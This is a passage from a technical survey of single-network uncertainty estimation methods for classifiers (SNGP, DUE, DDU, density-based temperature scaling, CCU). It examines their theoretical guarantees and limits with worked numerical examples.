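4. In the last pass over the training data, SNGP computes how uncertain the weights β are. It uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces their exact distribution with a bell-shaped one centred on the trained values. Its covariance is Σ = (τ*I* + ∑ᵢ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ)⁻¹. Here τ is a positive constant, *I* is the identity matrix, and *p*ᵢ is the network's probability for training example *i*.
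5. For a new input, the variance of the score is *v* = φᵀΣφ.
6. SNGP divides the score by √(1 + π*v*/8) and converts the result to a probability, so a higher variance pulls the probability towards one half.

The cosines in step 2 approximate the kernel. Multiplying the features of two inputs and adding up the products averages out the random shifts and leaves the average of cos(*w* · (*z* − *z*′)). For weights *w* drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of this average is exactly exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖²/2). With 1,024 features, the result is typically off by about 0.03. The approximation turns the Gaussian process into a linear model with 1,024 weights, so the computation no longer grows with the cube of the number of examples.

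For example, suppose τ is 1 and 100 training examples have the same feature vector, of length 1, and a predicted probability of 0.9. Each adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the sum in step 4, so the variance for a new input with the same features is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. For an input whose features have nothing in common with theirs, the variance stays at 1. Because each training example is weighted by *p*(1 − *p*), one with a predicted probability of 0.99 counts only about a twenty-fifth as much as one with a probability of 0.5, so examples on which the network is very confident hardly reduce the variance.

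Even the maximum variance may not lower the confidence much. A score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.93 with a variance of 1 and to 0.62 with a variance of 100. The scale of the variance depends on the kernel amplitude, which Liu and colleagues choose by minimising a proper scoring rule on held-out familiar data. Far from the data, SNGP relies mainly on the score itself. In an exact Gaussian process, the score returns to zero when the kernel values do, giving a probability of one half.

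DUE takes the same approach with a different approximation. It summarises the training data with a limited number of learned stand-ins, called inducing points, so its uncertainty grows with distance from those points. Liu and colleagues compared the two approximations on a one-dimensional regression problem with two groups of training points. With random features, the uncertainty returned to its starting value between the groups and beyond them, but with ripples, because cosines repeat. With inducing points, it did not return to that value in either region. Liu and colleagues note that more recent versions with inducing points may not have this problem.

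On two-dimensional problems such as two interlocking half-moons, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain near the boundary between the classes but confident far from all the data. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process layer on an unconstrained encoder also largely followed the boundary. Only SNGP's uncertainty resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. However, the network in this test first expanded its two inputs to 128 numbers and kept that size throughout. Image networks instead shrink their input, and this difference matters a great deal for the theory.

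### The minimax argument

The argument for measuring distance from the training data comes from decision theory. Liu and colleagues divide all possible inputs into a training domain and everything outside it. The network can learn the label probabilities from data inside the domain, but has no information about them outside it. They therefore treat prediction outside the domain as a game against an opponent who chooses the label probabilities that maximize the network's loss. The best prediction, called the minimax prediction, is the one with the lowest worst-case loss.

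They use a family of proper scoring rules that includes the Brier score. With several classes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences over all classes, so for two classes it is twice the one-class version used above. If the network gives class *k* the probability *p*ₖ, the worst nature can do is to make the least likely class the true one. The loss is then

worst-case loss = 1 + ∑ *p*ₖ² − 2 · (smallest *p*ₖ)

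The sum of squares is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, and so is the subtracted term at its highest. The uniform prediction is therefore the best one. With ten classes:

- A uniform prediction has a loss of 1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.
- A prediction of 0.5 for one class, with the rest spread evenly, has a worst-case loss of 1.17.
- A prediction of 1 for one class has a worst-case loss of 2.

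If the network can't be sure whether an input is in the domain, the best prediction is a mixture:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = P(in domain) · *p*(*y* | *x*, in domain) + P(outside) · uniform

Suppose the network gives an input a probability of 0.95 for "truck", and the input has a 60% chance of being in the domain. The mixture then gives "truck" a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61.

This result bounds the loss but not the calibration error. A uniform prediction over ten classes has a loss of 0.9 whatever the labels are. If the labels of unfamiliar inputs are evenly random, the prediction is perfectly calibrated and the whole loss comes from the randomness of the labels. If all unfamiliar inputs are trucks, the network assigns "truck" a probability of 0.1 when its true frequency is 1, and the whole loss is calibration error. A user who knows only that the loss is at most 0.9 can't tell which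 case applies.

The argument establishes that a good worst-case forecaster must distinguish inputs inside the domain from those outside it. Liu and colleagues also claim that this requires a good notion of the distance between the input and the training data, but they don't prove this, and whether it is true depends on what "distance" means.

### The definition of distance awareness

In Liu and colleagues, a prediction is distance aware if some measure *u* of its uncertainty satisfies

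*u*(*x*) = *v*(*d*(*x*)), where *d*(*x*) = average of *d*(*x*, *x*′) over the training inputs *x*′

and *v* is a monotonic function, here an increasing one. The function *d*(*x*, *x*′) is a "suitable" distance between inputs. So the definition measures how far an input is from the training data on average, and this can differ from whether there are any training data nearby.

Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius *r*. The centre is at distance *r* from all of them, so its mean distance is *r*. A point on the circle has a mean distance of 4*r*/π, or about 1.27*r*. By this definition, the centre is more familiar than the training inputs themselves, even though there is no training data inside the circle.

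The example also conflicts with the minimax argument. If the labels on the circle are clear, the best worst-case forecaster is confident on the circle and gives every class equal probability at the centre and far outside. Its uncertainty is high at mean distance *r*, low at 1.27*r* and high again farther out, so it is not a monotonic function of mean distance. Distance awareness, taken literally, is therefore not necessary for the best worst-case prediction.

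The 2020 version of the definition uses the mean squared distance. With straight-line distances, this equals the squared distance to the average training input plus a constant, so it is always lowest at that average, even if no training input resembles it. For the circle, it is *r*² at the centre and 2*r*² at the training points.

Both papers give a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel as the classic example of a distance-aware model, but it doesn't satisfy the definition either. Take 1,000 training points on the circle, a noise variance of 0.1, and a kernel range of a quarter of the radius, so that the kernel between the centre and any training point is exp(−8), or 0.0003. The prior variance is 1 everywhere. After conditioning on the data, the variance is at most 0.09 at each training point and still above 0.99 at the centre. The model should behave this way, so the fault is in the definition.

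Distance to the nearest training example would be a better choice. It is zero at the training points and *r* at the centre of the circle. It also fits better with bi-Lipschitz bounds. Because these apply to every pair of inputs, an input far from its nearest training example keeps at least a fixed fraction of that distance in the representation. But a single odd photograph in the training set makes everything around it look familiar. A Gaussian process with noise also accounts for how many training examples are nearby.

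### Which distance is suitable

The definition doesn't specify which distance to use. For sentences, Liu and colleagues want the distance to reflect similarity in meaning rather than the number of words that differ. However, spectral normalization controls only surface distances, such as those between pixel values.

Surface distance can overstate a difference in meaning, as with the shifted photo of a lesion, or understate it, as when adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Liu and colleagues reply that if the distance between representations has a lower bound relative to surface distance, it also has a looser one relative to distance in meaning. For example, if the distance between two inputs' representations is always at least a tenth of their surface distance, and two sentences are 100 times as far apart in meaning as on the surface, the distance between their representations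 is at least a thousandth of their distance in meaning. But that fraction depends on the pair of inputs. A single bound for all pairs would require a limit on the ratio of distance in meaning to surface distance, and nobody has such a limit for photographs or sentences.

Liu and colleagues suggest supplying the missing knowledge of which differences matter through data augmentation, in which experts create altered copies of training examples. Training can then teach the network to ignore an image's rotation but react to a "not" added in a sentence. They describe this protection as stronger but local, because it applies only near the training data, whereas spectral normalization applies to all inputs but treats all directions alike. The local protection may not help a hospital whose new photographs differ in a way that its experts didn't think of.

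### Bounds for a residual network

For the encoder, Liu and colleagues rely on a known result about residual networks, which they state as Proposition 3. It has three conditions:

- Each block has the form *h*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*).
- The input and the representation have the same number of dimensions.
- Each *g* stretches distances by at most a factor α, which is above 0 and at most 1. This factor is its Lipschitz constant.

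With *n* blocks, the whole encoder then multiplies every distance by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The lower bound holds because *g* can move two inputs towards each other by at most α times the distance between them, so each block leaves at least 1 − α times that distance. Over *n* blocks, these factors multiply to (1 − α)ⁿ.

The bounds weaken quickly as the number of blocks grows. The table gives them for ten blocks. Its last column applies the lower bound to an all-black and an all-white 32 by 32 colour image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each image has 3,072 values, so the two are √3,072, or about 55, apart, which is the largest possible distance between two such images.

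| α | Lower factor | Upper factor | Guaranteed distance between the black and white images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

With α = 0.5, the bound allows the black and white images to be as little as 0.05 apart in the representation. Their kernel value in SNGP's last layer could then be above 0.99, so the layer would treat them as nearly identical. The guarantee is true but too weak to be useful. With α = 1, which the proposition permits, there is no guarantee that different inputs stay apart. For example, the function *g*(*x*) = −*x* has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and *x* + *g*(*x*) maps every input to zero.

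These worst cases occur only if every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. A trained network may not do this, but the proposition doesn't rule it out. A small α would give useful bounds, but as Liu and colleagues note, it also pushes each block towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn.

### Encoders that shrink their input

Image classifiers don't satisfy the second condition, because the encoder typically reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred numbers. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no map from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz, whatever the constants. A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never gives two different inputs the same representation. A theorem L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911 implies that no map to fewer dimensions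 can meet both requirements, even within a small region of the input space.

A less formal version of the argument shows how to find inputs that collapse. If the encoder reduces 3,072 numbers to 640, at any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step leaves the representation almost unchanged. A step of length *ε* in such a direction changes the representation by an amount of the order of *ε*². After 100 such steps of length 0.1, without doubling back, the image has moved by about 10 and the representation by an amount of the order of 100 × 0.1² = 1. With 10,000 steps of length 0.001, the image moves just as far, but the representation moves by only about 0.01.

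Smith and colleagues claim only that earlier work on these methods had overlooked the mathematics, not that it is new. The 2020 version of the proposition doesn't mention equal dimensions, although a block can add *x* to *g*(*x*) only if they have the same size. The 2022 version states this condition and cites Smith and colleagues on the loss of information.

Implementations typically don't meet the third condition either. Spectral normalization estimates how much each weight matrix can stretch its input and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a limit *c*. The proposition requires a limit of at most 1, and its bound is useful only if the limit is below 1. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work typically set it between 3 and 6. With a limit of 3, a block can move two inputs towards each other by more than the distance between them, so no lower bound remains. In Smith and colleagues'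 tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raising the limit from 0.9 to 3 increased accuracy from 94.5% to 95.8%.

Liu and colleagues treat *c* as a setting to tune on validation data. Such data usually resemble the training data, so tuning favours the value of *c* that works best on familiar inputs. It doesn't test whether the encoder keeps unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones.

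Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*, tried to repair the step that reduces the dimension. Their network predicts the condition of capacitors at a particle accelerator from electrical waveforms. They replaced its first layer with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which the training data vary most, and kept the top 64. They proved a limit on how much this can reduce a training example's length. In their data, the limit was about 12, and every example had a length of more than 39. The actual reduction was at most about 0.015.

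In their comparison, distances in the representation followed distances in the input much more closely than with a spectrally normalized first layer. But the bound covers only the training examples. The first layer discards the directions in which those examples hardly vary, so a new waveform that differs from them only in such a direction would get the same representation as a familiar one, just as (1, 1000) did in the toy problem.

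### Approximate preservation

Liu and colleagues reply that strict preservation of distances is "both impossible and likely undesirable". A classifier has to ignore some differences to generalise, so they aim for a compromise between discarding and keeping information. The 2020 paper also points out that a map can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof if the inputs that matter occupy only a small part of the space, as realistic photographs may. However, unfamiliar inputs may lie outside that part.

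Approximate distance preservation is a reasonable design goal, but a guarantee would need to state which distances are preserved. Smith and colleagues offer an answer in terms of frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness varies across an image. The outline of a lesion consists mainly of low frequencies, and fine skin texture of high ones. When a network shrinks an image, it in effect applies a step that keeps the size and then drops pixels, such as every second one. Dropping pixels can erase a fine pattern or make it look like a coarser one, but it leaves slow variations intact. A network that halves the image twice can keep only the lowest quarter of the frequencies.

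Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block preserves low-frequency distances up to a constant factor if the Lipschitz constant of *g* is below 1 and low frequencies dominate the difference between the two images. The result extends to a whole network only if low frequencies also dominate the difference between the intermediate representations at every block. They don't prove that this holds, and they give no lower bound for images that differ mainly in fine detail. If the second hospital's camera adds a fine grain to its photographs, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder's representations will reflect the difference.

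Tests on three image datasets gave mixed support. On CIFAR-10, low frequencies dominated in 66% of the inputs, and inside the network the share ranged from below 20% to above 90%, so the theorem's conditions often failed. Yet *g* still shrank low-frequency distances, as the conditions are meant to ensure, in every case tested on CIFAR-10, even with a limit of 9 or no spectral normalization. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *g* shrank these distances in every case with limits below 1, but in only about 55% to 69% of cases in the first block with looser limits or none.

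Smith and colleagues then searched for failures. Their algorithm starts from an image and repeatedly takes random steps, removing from each the part that would change the distance from the original representation. It found images that were clearly different in pixel distance but close in representation. It also found them when the steps were restricted to low frequencies, where the theorem might seem to offer protection. This happened because low frequencies didn't dominate inside the network. Filtering out the high frequencies after each block stopped this, but accuracy fell considerably. Collapse therefore seems rare among ordinary photographs, but a search can find it, and no theorem establishes how often a new camera or a new kind of lesion will cause it.

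It is also unclear how much distance preservation contributes to these methods' good results. Smith and colleagues measured the chance that their networks gave an image from an unfamiliar dataset a higher uncertainty score than a familiar image from CIFAR-10. The networks without spectral normalization had the highest average on both unfamiliar datasets. On photographs of house numbers they averaged 95.6%, compared with 91.7% to 94.1% for the normalized networks, although results varied by up to about three points between training runs. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from 100 other classes, they averaged 90.2%, compared with 86.8% to 89.7%.

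Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP, spectral normalization and a Gaussian process layer, separately. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process layer without normalization had the same calibration error on familiar data as the full method (0.017) and nearly the same detection scores, though in the 2020 version of this test, normalization had reduced the calibration error from 0.029 to 0.018. Normalization clearly helped a language model that has to recognise requests outside a chatbot's services, raising the detection score from 0.94 to 0.97 and cutting the calibration error from 0.075 to 0.014. These comparisons don't show whether normalization helps by preserving distances, since it also changes how the network trains.

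## Uncertainty from the density of internal features

Unlike SNGP and DUE, DDU keeps the ordinary softmax layer and adds its density-based uncertainty estimate after training.

### How DDU works

Mukhoti and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. Where the network shrinks an image, its shortcut connections average neighbouring values instead of keeping one and dropping the rest, so that less information gets lost.
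2. Run the training data through the encoder once. For each class *c*, compute the mean *μ*₍c₎ and covariance *Σ*₍c₎ of the representations, and the class's share *π*₍c₎ of the training data.
3. For a new input with representation *z*, compute the density *q*(*z*) = ∑ *π*₍c₎ · N(*z*; *μ*₍c₎, *Σ*₍c₎), where N is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. Compute the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures aleatoric uncertainty.
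5. If the density is below a threshold, such as the value that 99% of training examples exceed, treat the input as unfamiliar. Otherwise, high entropy marks it as ambiguous and low entropy as clear.

Suppose the representation is a single number, *z*. Benign lesions are normally distributed around 0 and melanomas around 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the lesions are melanomas. The density is 0.38 at the benign centre, 0.02 at the melanoma centre and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ at *z* = 12. A softmax fitted to these data would assign an input at *z* = 12 a melanoma probability of almost 1, but DDU flags it as unfamiliar. However, the 99% threshold also flags about 12% of the melanomas and only 0.4% of the benign lesions, because a rare class has a low density everywhere. The classifier labels about 96% of the flagged melanomas correctly.

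DDU keeps the softmax because, as Mukhoti and colleagues prove, a mixture with one component per class may be unable to give both the best density estimate and the best class probabilities. Because the two parts are separate, an engineer can recalibrate the softmax without affecting the density.

The method detects unfamiliar images well on several benchmarks. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then showed them pictures of clothing. The chance that a picture of clothing got a higher uncertainty score than a digit was 99.9% with DDU's density and 83% with softmax entropy. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the equivalent chance was 97.9% with DDU, 97.7% with an ensemble of five and 94.4% with softmax entropy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, DDU reached only 59% to 63% against a set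 of deliberately difficult images from other classes, where guessing gives 50%, but it still did better than ensembles of the same networks.

Without spectral normalization, the score on house numbers fell from 97.9% to 96.1%. An older type of network without residual connections reached about 89%, with or without normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the residual connections probably matter more, although the two types of network also differ in other ways. In the digit experiment, they set the normalization limit to 3, which is too high for the bi-Lipschitz proposition to apply.

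### From low density to likely error

Mukhoti and colleagues write that where the density is low, "we cannot trust the predictions". This treats density as a measure of reliability, which assumes that predictions are more likely to be wrong where the density is lower. The assumption combines two claims, and a guarantee would have to establish both that inputs with a lower density are less familiar and that less familiar inputs are harder to label.

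### Density depends on the coordinates

One might blame a detector's mistakes on a poor estimate of the density. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem remains even if the estimate is exact. Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when a change of coordinates stretches or squeezes the space. For an increasing function *f* of one variable,

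density at *f*(*x*) in the new coordinate = *p*(*x*) / *f*′(*x*)

where *p* is the original density and *f*′ is the slope of *f*. With several variables, the factor by which *f* changes a small volume takes the place of the slope.

Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*. The table compares the points 0.1 and 0.9 in three coordinates.

| Coordinate | Density, written in terms of *x* | At *x* = 0.1 | At *x* = 0.9 | Point with the lower density |
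|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2*x* | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| *x*³ | 2/(3*x*) | 6.7 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The ranking reverses because cubing squeezes small numbers together. Inputs between 0.10 and 0.11 make up 0.21% of the data in every coordinate. They cover a length of 0.01 in *x* but only 0.00033 in *x*³, so the same probability occupies about a thirtieth of the length. No information is lost, since the cube root of *x*³ is *x*.

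Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at every input equals that score. The construction stretches a single variable by the ratio of the old density to the desired one. In the example above, a desired density of 1 gives *x*². Requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard bell curve, doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of any two inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

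The objection rests on a principle of invariance, which holds that with unlimited data and model capacity, the result of anomaly detection should not depend on which continuous, invertible coordinates describe the inputs. For example, a lesion doesn't become unusual just because a camera stores brightness on a different scale. A density threshold violates this principle, whereas a perfect classifier satisfies it because one can convert the new coordinates back and apply the old rule.

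### Whether learned features are the right coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the problem persists even if the features contain only relevant information and each corresponds to one meaningful variable, so it can affect DDU even though training has shaped its features to distinguish the classes. For example, one network might represent a lesion's size by its diameter and another by its area, which are both meaningful but are related like *x* and *x*² in the table.

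Training also leaves much of the representation undetermined. If a last layer turns 640 features into ten class scores, the features can change in at least 630 independent directions without affecting any score. The classification loss therefore doesn't determine how the encoder spreads inputs along those directions, but the density depends on that spread.

A bi-Lipschitz bound limits how much densities can be distorted, but in high dimensions the limit is too loose to guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. For example, an invertible change of coordinates in 640 dimensions that multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 and 1.01 can still change the ratio of the densities at two points by a factor of up to 1.01⁶⁴⁰, or about 580. With an upper limit of 1.1, the ratio can change by a factor of up to about 10²⁶.

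The choice of scale also complicates one of DDU's own tests. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the average log-density of CIFAR-10 test images rose from −1,715 to −325 when they trained on all the data instead of a tenth of it, as expected if low density indicates missing knowledge. But the two networks have different features, which may differ in scale. Multiplying every entry of a representation by ten lowers the log-density by 1,179 if there are 512 entries, the usual number for the type of network they used, and leaves the ranking of images by density unchanged. The size of the rise therefore means little, though the rise itself may still reflect greater knowledge, since the density also closely tracked the disagreement within an ensemble.

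The reply gives a guarantee only if it comes with a proof about how unfamiliar inputs are distributed in the representation space. If *r*(*z*) is the density of unfamiliar inputs there and *q*(*z*) is the density of familiar ones, then by Bayes' rule the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to *r*(*z*)/*q*(*z*). A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so this ratio satisfies the invariance principle. DDU uses only *q*(*z*), which gives the same ranking as the ratio if *r*(*z*) is constant, meaning that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly through the representation space.

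A weaker condition would still guarantee some comparisons between inputs. Suppose *r* varies by at most a factor of *K*, and the fitted Gaussians' density estimates for familiar inputs are off by at most a factor of *L*. Then, if one input's estimated density is lower than another's by more than a factor of *KL*², it is certainly the more likely of the two to be unfamiliar. With *K* = 10 and *L* = 2, a 40-fold difference would be enough. But the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs from which to estimate *K*, and very few examples in the sparse regions where *L* matters most.

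Experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* suggest that real features can be far from meeting this condition. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. A distance score based on Gaussians fitted to each class ranked dogs as less familiar than the training classes only 53.7% of the time. In a test on features from an ImageNet classifier, detection improved steadily as the researchers made the Gaussians fit the familiar data worse.

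A density model that fits familiar inputs worse can be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. For example, if familiar inputs follow a standard bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, then the larger an input is, the more likely it is to be unfamiliar. But the exact density of the familiar inputs is the same at −3 and 3. Given one input of each kind, it ranks the unfamiliar one as more suspicious 86% of the time, whereas a model centred far to the left does so 92% of the time.

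The paper also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features to measure how much of the difference the features retain. Even with the largest network tested, the classifier's ranking score was more than five percentage points short of perfect on the hardest comparison. A more flexible classifier might do better, so the shortfall isn't a strict limit. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space improved the distance score by over ten points on average, but those directions differed between unfamiliar datasets, so choosing them requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the detector is supposed to find.

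### Familiar but hard, unfamiliar but easy

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not measure the chance of error. Suppose the second hospital's classifier labels 1,000 photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Density | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lesions, usual camera | 700 | High | 7 |
| Borderline lesions, usual camera | 200 | High | 80 |
| Clear lesions, new camera | 100 | Low | 3 |

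The borderline lesions are familiar because the first hospital had many of them, but early melanomas and moles still look alike. The new camera gives its photographs an unfamiliar tint, but the lesions are easy to recognise. A doctor who reviews the 100 low-density photographs finds 3 of the 90 errors and 97 correct labels. Clear and ambiguous digits also overlapped in density in the experiment with digits. Softmax entropy may catch many of the borderline cases, which is why DDU reports it separately, but it doesn't make low density a sign of error.

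*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) calls an input "out of model scope" if the classifier gets it wrong, and notes that training sets often contain such inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, report that excellent detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on that task doesn't identify the one best at catching errors.

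A shift in the inputs also does not always make the stated confidence unreliable. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for confidence to be calibrated under covariate shift, and shows that this condition can hold even when the input distributions differ. If the classifier states a confidence of 0.97 for each photograph from the new camera and labels 97% of them correctly, it is perfectly calibrated on them. Lowering its confidence to 0.80 because of their low density would create a calibration error of 0.17.

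### Density as a correction to confidence

Some methods use density to adjust the softmax probabilities instead of overriding them. They can then use labelled data to set how strongly density affects the probabilities. The simplest starting point is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the predicted label.

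Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, give each input its own temperature:

*S*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*₍L₎*s*₍L₎

Here *s*₁ to *s*₍L₎ are the distances from the input to its *k*-th nearest training example in each of several layers, with *k* between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. If the scores for melanoma and benign are 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 0.95 and a temperature of 2 gives 0.82. The method chooses the weights by minimising the squared error on held-out familiar data. It allows only positive weights for the distances, because a negative weight would make the network more confident about outliers. The method therefore partly assumes that the network is more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

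Tomani and colleagues measured calibration error on clean images and on images with five levels of corruption, such as noise or blur. The correction reduced temperature scaling's average error over all levels from 6.6% to 4.8% for one ImageNet network and from 11.5% to 6.5% for one trained on CIFAR-100. For another CIFAR-100 network, it made almost no difference to temperature scaling and increased the error of a different calibration method from 11.0% to 15.0%.

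Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, apply the idea to self-driving cars, where a detector has to locate objects in three dimensions. Their detector represents each possible object by a list of 256 numbers. They fit a normalizing flow for each class to the lists that matched real objects in training, and express the log-density of a new list as a deviation *d* from its average on calibration data. The temperature is then

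*T*(*d*) = *T* · (1 + *γ* tanh(*s* · *d*))

Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so density can change the temperature by at most a fraction *γ*. The researchers fit *T* and *s* on familiar data.

They also combine density with isotonic regression, which learns a non-decreasing step function that maps the detector's confidence to the observed share of correct detections. The table gives the calibration error for this version, which uses a separate calibrator for each class. "Corrupted" data simulate problems such as snow or sensor faults. LiDAR measures distances with laser light.

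| Detector | Test data | Without density | With density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Familiar | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Camera | Corrupted | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Camera | Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| LiDAR | Familiar | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| LiDAR | Corrupted | 7.1% | 6.9% |

Density helped most in the move to Singapore, where it removed nearly a third of the remaining error. Under corruption it removed about 3%, and the error stayed more than twice as high as on familiar data. It made a larger difference with a weaker calibrator. With one isotonic function for all classes, density reduced the LiDAR detector's error under corruption from 15.7% to 10.0%. Beemelmanns and colleagues also used density to adjust the stated uncertainty about each object's position and size. This usually helped, but one version made the uncertainty about size less accurate for the camera detector under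 corruption.

Neither method has a theorem for shifted data. Both learn from familiar inputs how errors increase as density falls, and rely on the same relationship holding for unfamiliar ones. The newer method limits the temperature, which prevents extreme corrections but also allows a very strange object to keep a high confidence. For example, if *T* is 1.5 and *γ* is 0.5, the temperature can't exceed 2.25. A detection with a score of 6 has a confidence of 0.98 at the ordinary temperature, and its confidence can't fall below 0.93, however low its density.

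## Guarantees of low confidence far from the training data

Ordinary networks tend to become more confident far from the training data, and a correction fitted to familiar data can leave that confidence high. Some single-network methods come with theorems that rule out high confidence for certain inputs. These theorems are consistent with the two-worlds argument.

### Why ordinary networks become more confident

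Most image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input *x*, a ReLU network's confidence at α*x* tends to 1 as the factor α grows. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, α*x* moves outward along a ray. The ray can't re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From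 then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The only condition is that no two class scores have the same linear part in any region, and Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Suppose the melanoma score in the last region exceeds the benign score by 0.2α − 1. The melanoma probability is then 0.5 at α = 5, 0.73 at α = 10, 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50. Temperature scaling only delays the rise. With a temperature of 10, the probability is 0.71 at α = 50 but still passes 0.9999 by α = 500.

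The theorem also covers networks with convolutions, pooling and residual connections, and spectral normalization only rescales the weights. The theorem therefore applies to DDU's softmax probabilities, though not to its density.

For classifiers that add up RBF kernels around the training examples, however, Hein and colleagues proved that the probability of each of *K* classes approaches 1/*K* far from the training data. They also gave a distance beyond which the probabilities stay within a chosen margin of 1/*K*. For example, if the kernel is exp(−*d*²/2), there are two classes, and the kernel weights for the two classes differ by 10 in total, both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55 for any input more than 3.05 from every training example. SNGP and DUQ also use such kernels, but they apply them to representations, so distance in the input space matters only if the encoder preserves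 it.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the small alterations of those images that raised confidence most. This increased the median factor to 45 for CIFAR-10 and to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits, but scaling could still produce high confidence. They concluded that only a change of architecture can remove the problem.

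### A second density for everything else

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, made such a change. Their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), adds two density models to the classifier: *q*(*x*) for familiar inputs and *r*(*x*) for outside ones. With *M* classes, the probability of class *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = [*p*(*y* | *x*, familiar) · *q*(*x*) + (λ/*M*) · *r*(*x*)] / [*q*(*x*) + λ · *r*(*x*)]

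where λ is how many times as common outside inputs are as familiar ones. Meinke and Hein set it to 1. This is the minimax mixture from the argument for distance awareness, with an estimate of the chance that an input is familiar. It depends on the ratio of the two densities, whereas DDU uses only the density of familiar inputs. Whatever the classifier does,

confidence ≤ (1/*M*) · [1 + ((*M* − 1)/λ) · *q*(*x*)/*r*(*x*)]

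Both densities are sums of bell curves, 100 each in the experiments, and training keeps every curve in *r* wider than every curve in *q*. Far from all the centres, the narrow curves fall off faster than the wide ones, so *q*/*r* goes to zero. The theorem is that for any *ε* above zero, there is a finite distance such that the confidence is at most (1 + *ε*)/*M* for every input farther than that from the nearest training example.

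For example, suppose there are two classes and each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outside inputs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Even if the classifier is certain of its label, the combined confidence is at most 0.95 at 0, 0.79 at 2, 0.55 at 3 and 0.502 at 4. The input must be at least 3.02 from the centre to guarantee a confidence of 0.55 or less. The published formula gives a distance of 2.16 if there is a training example at 0, but the confidence at that distance can still be 0.75. The last term of the formula is missing a factor of √2. Correcting it changes the distance, but a finite distance still exists.

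CCU's second theorem bounds its confidence over a ball around an input. Meinke and Hein applied the theorem to 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence stays below 1.1/*M*, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched the same balls for images on which other methods were confident. In every ball, they found images on which an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 was more confident than it was on the median familiar photograph.

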